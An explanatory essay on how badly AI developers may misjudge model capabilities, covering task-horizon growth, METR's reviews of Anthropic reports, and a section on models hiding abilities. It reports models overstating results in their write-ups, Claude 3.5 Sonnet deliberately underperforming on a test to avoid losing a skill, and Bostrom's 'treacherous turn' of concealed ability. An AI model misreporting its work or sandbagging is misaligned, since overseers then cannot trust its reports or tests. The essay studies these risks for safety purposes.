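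In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, so a manager who read only those would have thought the models were better researchers than they were. This is a problem for companies that increasingly use models to help judge models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk.

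The study is weak evidence about the most these models could achieve, because it used only one problem and a laboratory might spend far more than Epoch did. It does provide good evidence that a model's own account of its work needs checking.

People who use AI every day can misjudge it too. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. The programmers expected the tools to cut the time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but afterwards they still thought the tools had saved them about 20 per cent. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging them.

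In recent years, forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models would score on tests, and people have tended to overestimate how much models with those scores would help in practice. A developer could easily make both mistakes about the same model.

### Twice as fast, or twelve times

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research is unusually useful for judging how far wrong developers could be, because outsiders later checked it against the company's private data. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.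 METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was true of the central estimate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and most readers would have taken the phrase to mean that the company was comfortably short of two. The wording misled them more than any mistake in measurement did.

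The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than that difference. METR's best guess for October was about 2, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The benchmark data alone gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the assumptions fitted about equally well. METR was this unsure even though it had seen internal training metrics and interviewed staff. It had not asked to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

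In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the figures 12 and two may fit together. Suppose that new ideas depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments, so that

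rate of new ideas = √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, researchers who work nine times as fast produce ideas only three times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and that growth hasn't sped up in the same way. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress requires ideas to arrive two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her model is very simple, and she had not seen the unredacted evidence. But the model shows how someone could be wrong by a factor of six just by confusing how fast researchers work with how fast research advances.

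Google DeepMind's statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment. But The News International reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

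Both statements could be true. AI might be a major reason for continued progress without speeding it up, if it is only making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and people inside the company might not all give the same answer.

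### A six-month-old test

METR's other recent review concerned misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

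If a model is safe mostly because it is weak, a mistake about its capabilities is also a mistake about its safety. Developers also can't rely on models being weak for long. At the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues, the length of task the best models can do grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. The table compares this with growth at the older doubling time of seven months.

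| Age of the measurement | Growth at the older rate | Growth at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Suppose the best model six months ago had an even chance of completing a four-hour task. The best model today would have an even chance of completing a task of nearly 13 hours. On the simple curve with *k* = 1, the best model's chance of completing an eight-hour task would have risen from 33 to 61 per cent. Someone using the old result would expect today's best model to fail at that task, when it is more likely to succeed.

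An old test result is still accurate for the model tested, whose weights haven't changed, but it goes out of date as a claim about the best current models. A company that tests each new model promptly will be less wrong than a government that waits for public releases, since the company may already be using a model internally before releasing it. Outside reviews also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. At the 2026 rate, that is long enough for the length of tasks models can complete to double.

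The same arithmetic gives some idea of when a mistake would be implausibly large. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length takes almost exactly two years to grow by a factor of 100. A developer that underestimated a model it had just tested by a factor of 100 would have missed as much ability as the whole field gains in two years.

Gaps of that size have happened on a single test. PaLM's score on MATH rose by more than forecasters had expected from several years of progress. A gap that large across most kinds of work is much less plausible. A model that was far better at everything would probably have a lower loss than developers had forecast, and for the gap to go unnoticed, testers would also have to miss its ability on thousands of unrelated tasks. But a narrow ability barely affects the loss, and testers can easily miss it if they never test for it. Developers are therefore likely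 to make occasional large mistakes about particular abilities and much smaller mistakes about a model's general level.

Testers can judge a model's general level of capability even when their tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before (METR, 2026). METR couldn't use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but it still thought the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended task, for example, the model had chosen poor measures of success.

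### A system that hides what it can do

This reasoning assumes that a model isn't failing on purpose. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a sufficiently intelligent AI whose goals conflicted with its makers' might "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests" until it was too strong for anyone to stop. Inspecting the AI's internals might not reveal this, because it could disguise its planning if it suspected surveillance. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stopped pretending.

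If a system could perfectly hide its capabilities in tests, there would be no obvious limit to how far its developers could underestimate it. An extremely strong system could get the same test results as a weak one.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to one about God. Suppose a deer dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering seems pointless, and a perfectly good and powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering, so the deer's death is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, and that for all anyone knows, the suffering was necessary for some good beyond human understanding.

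Critics think this reply proves too much. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a bleeding child tied to a tree in the woods. By the same reasoning, the child's suffering might serve some hidden good, so he ought to be unsure whether to help.

Danaher worries that Bostrom's argument has a similar drawback. If an AI that seems harmless or incapable might only be pretending, good test results can never reassure anyone. In 2015, Danaher asked whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already be pretending.

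Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to treat the conclusion as absurd and reject the reasoning behind it, much as people ignore David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is to accept it, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom was and should shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he mentions a reason to be more sceptical about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence of his intentions, whereas laboratory tests show only a small part of what an AI might do.

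I think the best answer to Danaher is that hiding an ability is itself an ability. A system has to recognise a test, work out which result would serve its purposes, and produce that result without being detected. Watson could do none of this. We can therefore suspect modern models of hiding abilities without suspecting every machine.

The idea that a model could hide an ability is less outlandish than it was in 2015. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that their arithmetic skills would be removed if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. The researchers had set up the situation to tempt the models, and they caught the underperformance easily because they knew what the model could do without the document. The experiment shows that a model can deliberately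 underperform, but not that one has hidden an ability its developers didn't know about.

The better a model could hide its ability, the less its test results should reassure a developer. A post on Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, suggests that someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule should heavily discount the danger after seeing a lot of evidence that an AI is harmless. This reasoning holds for a model that deceives clumsily, but not for one that deceives perfectly.

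Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is hiding a dangerous skill, and the model then fails 300 tests of that skill. A model without the skill would fail them all.

| How often a hiding model slips | Chance of 300 failures if it is hiding the skill | Chance that it is hiding the skill, after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 97% | 9.7% |
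| Never | 100% | 10% |

The calculation generously treats slips as independent, though a model that avoids one mistake will probably avoid similar ones. It still shows that developers need to know the values in the first column, which repeating the same tests doesn't reveal.

Developers can learn something about how far wrong they could be by training models to hide skills and then trying to recover those skills. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the hidden skill. This is encouraging because such training doesn't rely on the model's cooperation in the way an ordinary test does. But these models weren't trying to resist the training, and good demonstrations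 are hard to produce for a skill that no person has.

Anthropic's August report argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed among the argument's limitations the possibility that the models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". Developers should also be cautious because models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting more difficult.

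### Acting on a rough estimate

While these questions remain open, companies can leave a safety margin, as Davidson and colleagues suggested. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule that out.

A company can estimate how much earlier a safety margin would require it to take precautions. Suppose a model would need strict precautions once it could do 40-hour tasks. If tests may understate a model's horizon by a factor of two, and three months may pass before the next test, during which the horizon grows 1.8 times, the precautions should start when the measured horizon reaches 40 / (2 × 1.8), or about 11 hours. At the 2026 rate, that is about six and a half months earlier than a company with perfect information would start them.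 A company in a race will not want to start that early, so it will be tempted to assume that its tests miss less than they do.

Testing more often shrinks the part of the margin that comes from delay, but not the part that comes from abilities every round misses. Each round should therefore include some methods that the last one didn't.

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that a company has overlooked or doesn't want to find. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence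 that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

But reviewers mostly depend on the company they are reviewing. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In the later study of research speed, METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

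A company can also set a threshold that depends on what it expects as well as what it has measured. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

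This lets a company act without settling whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.1. But the company's expectation could also be too low, as forecasts of this quantity have been. A company that had expected at most 1.3, as Greenblatt did, would not have triggered the threshold until its measurements required it to.
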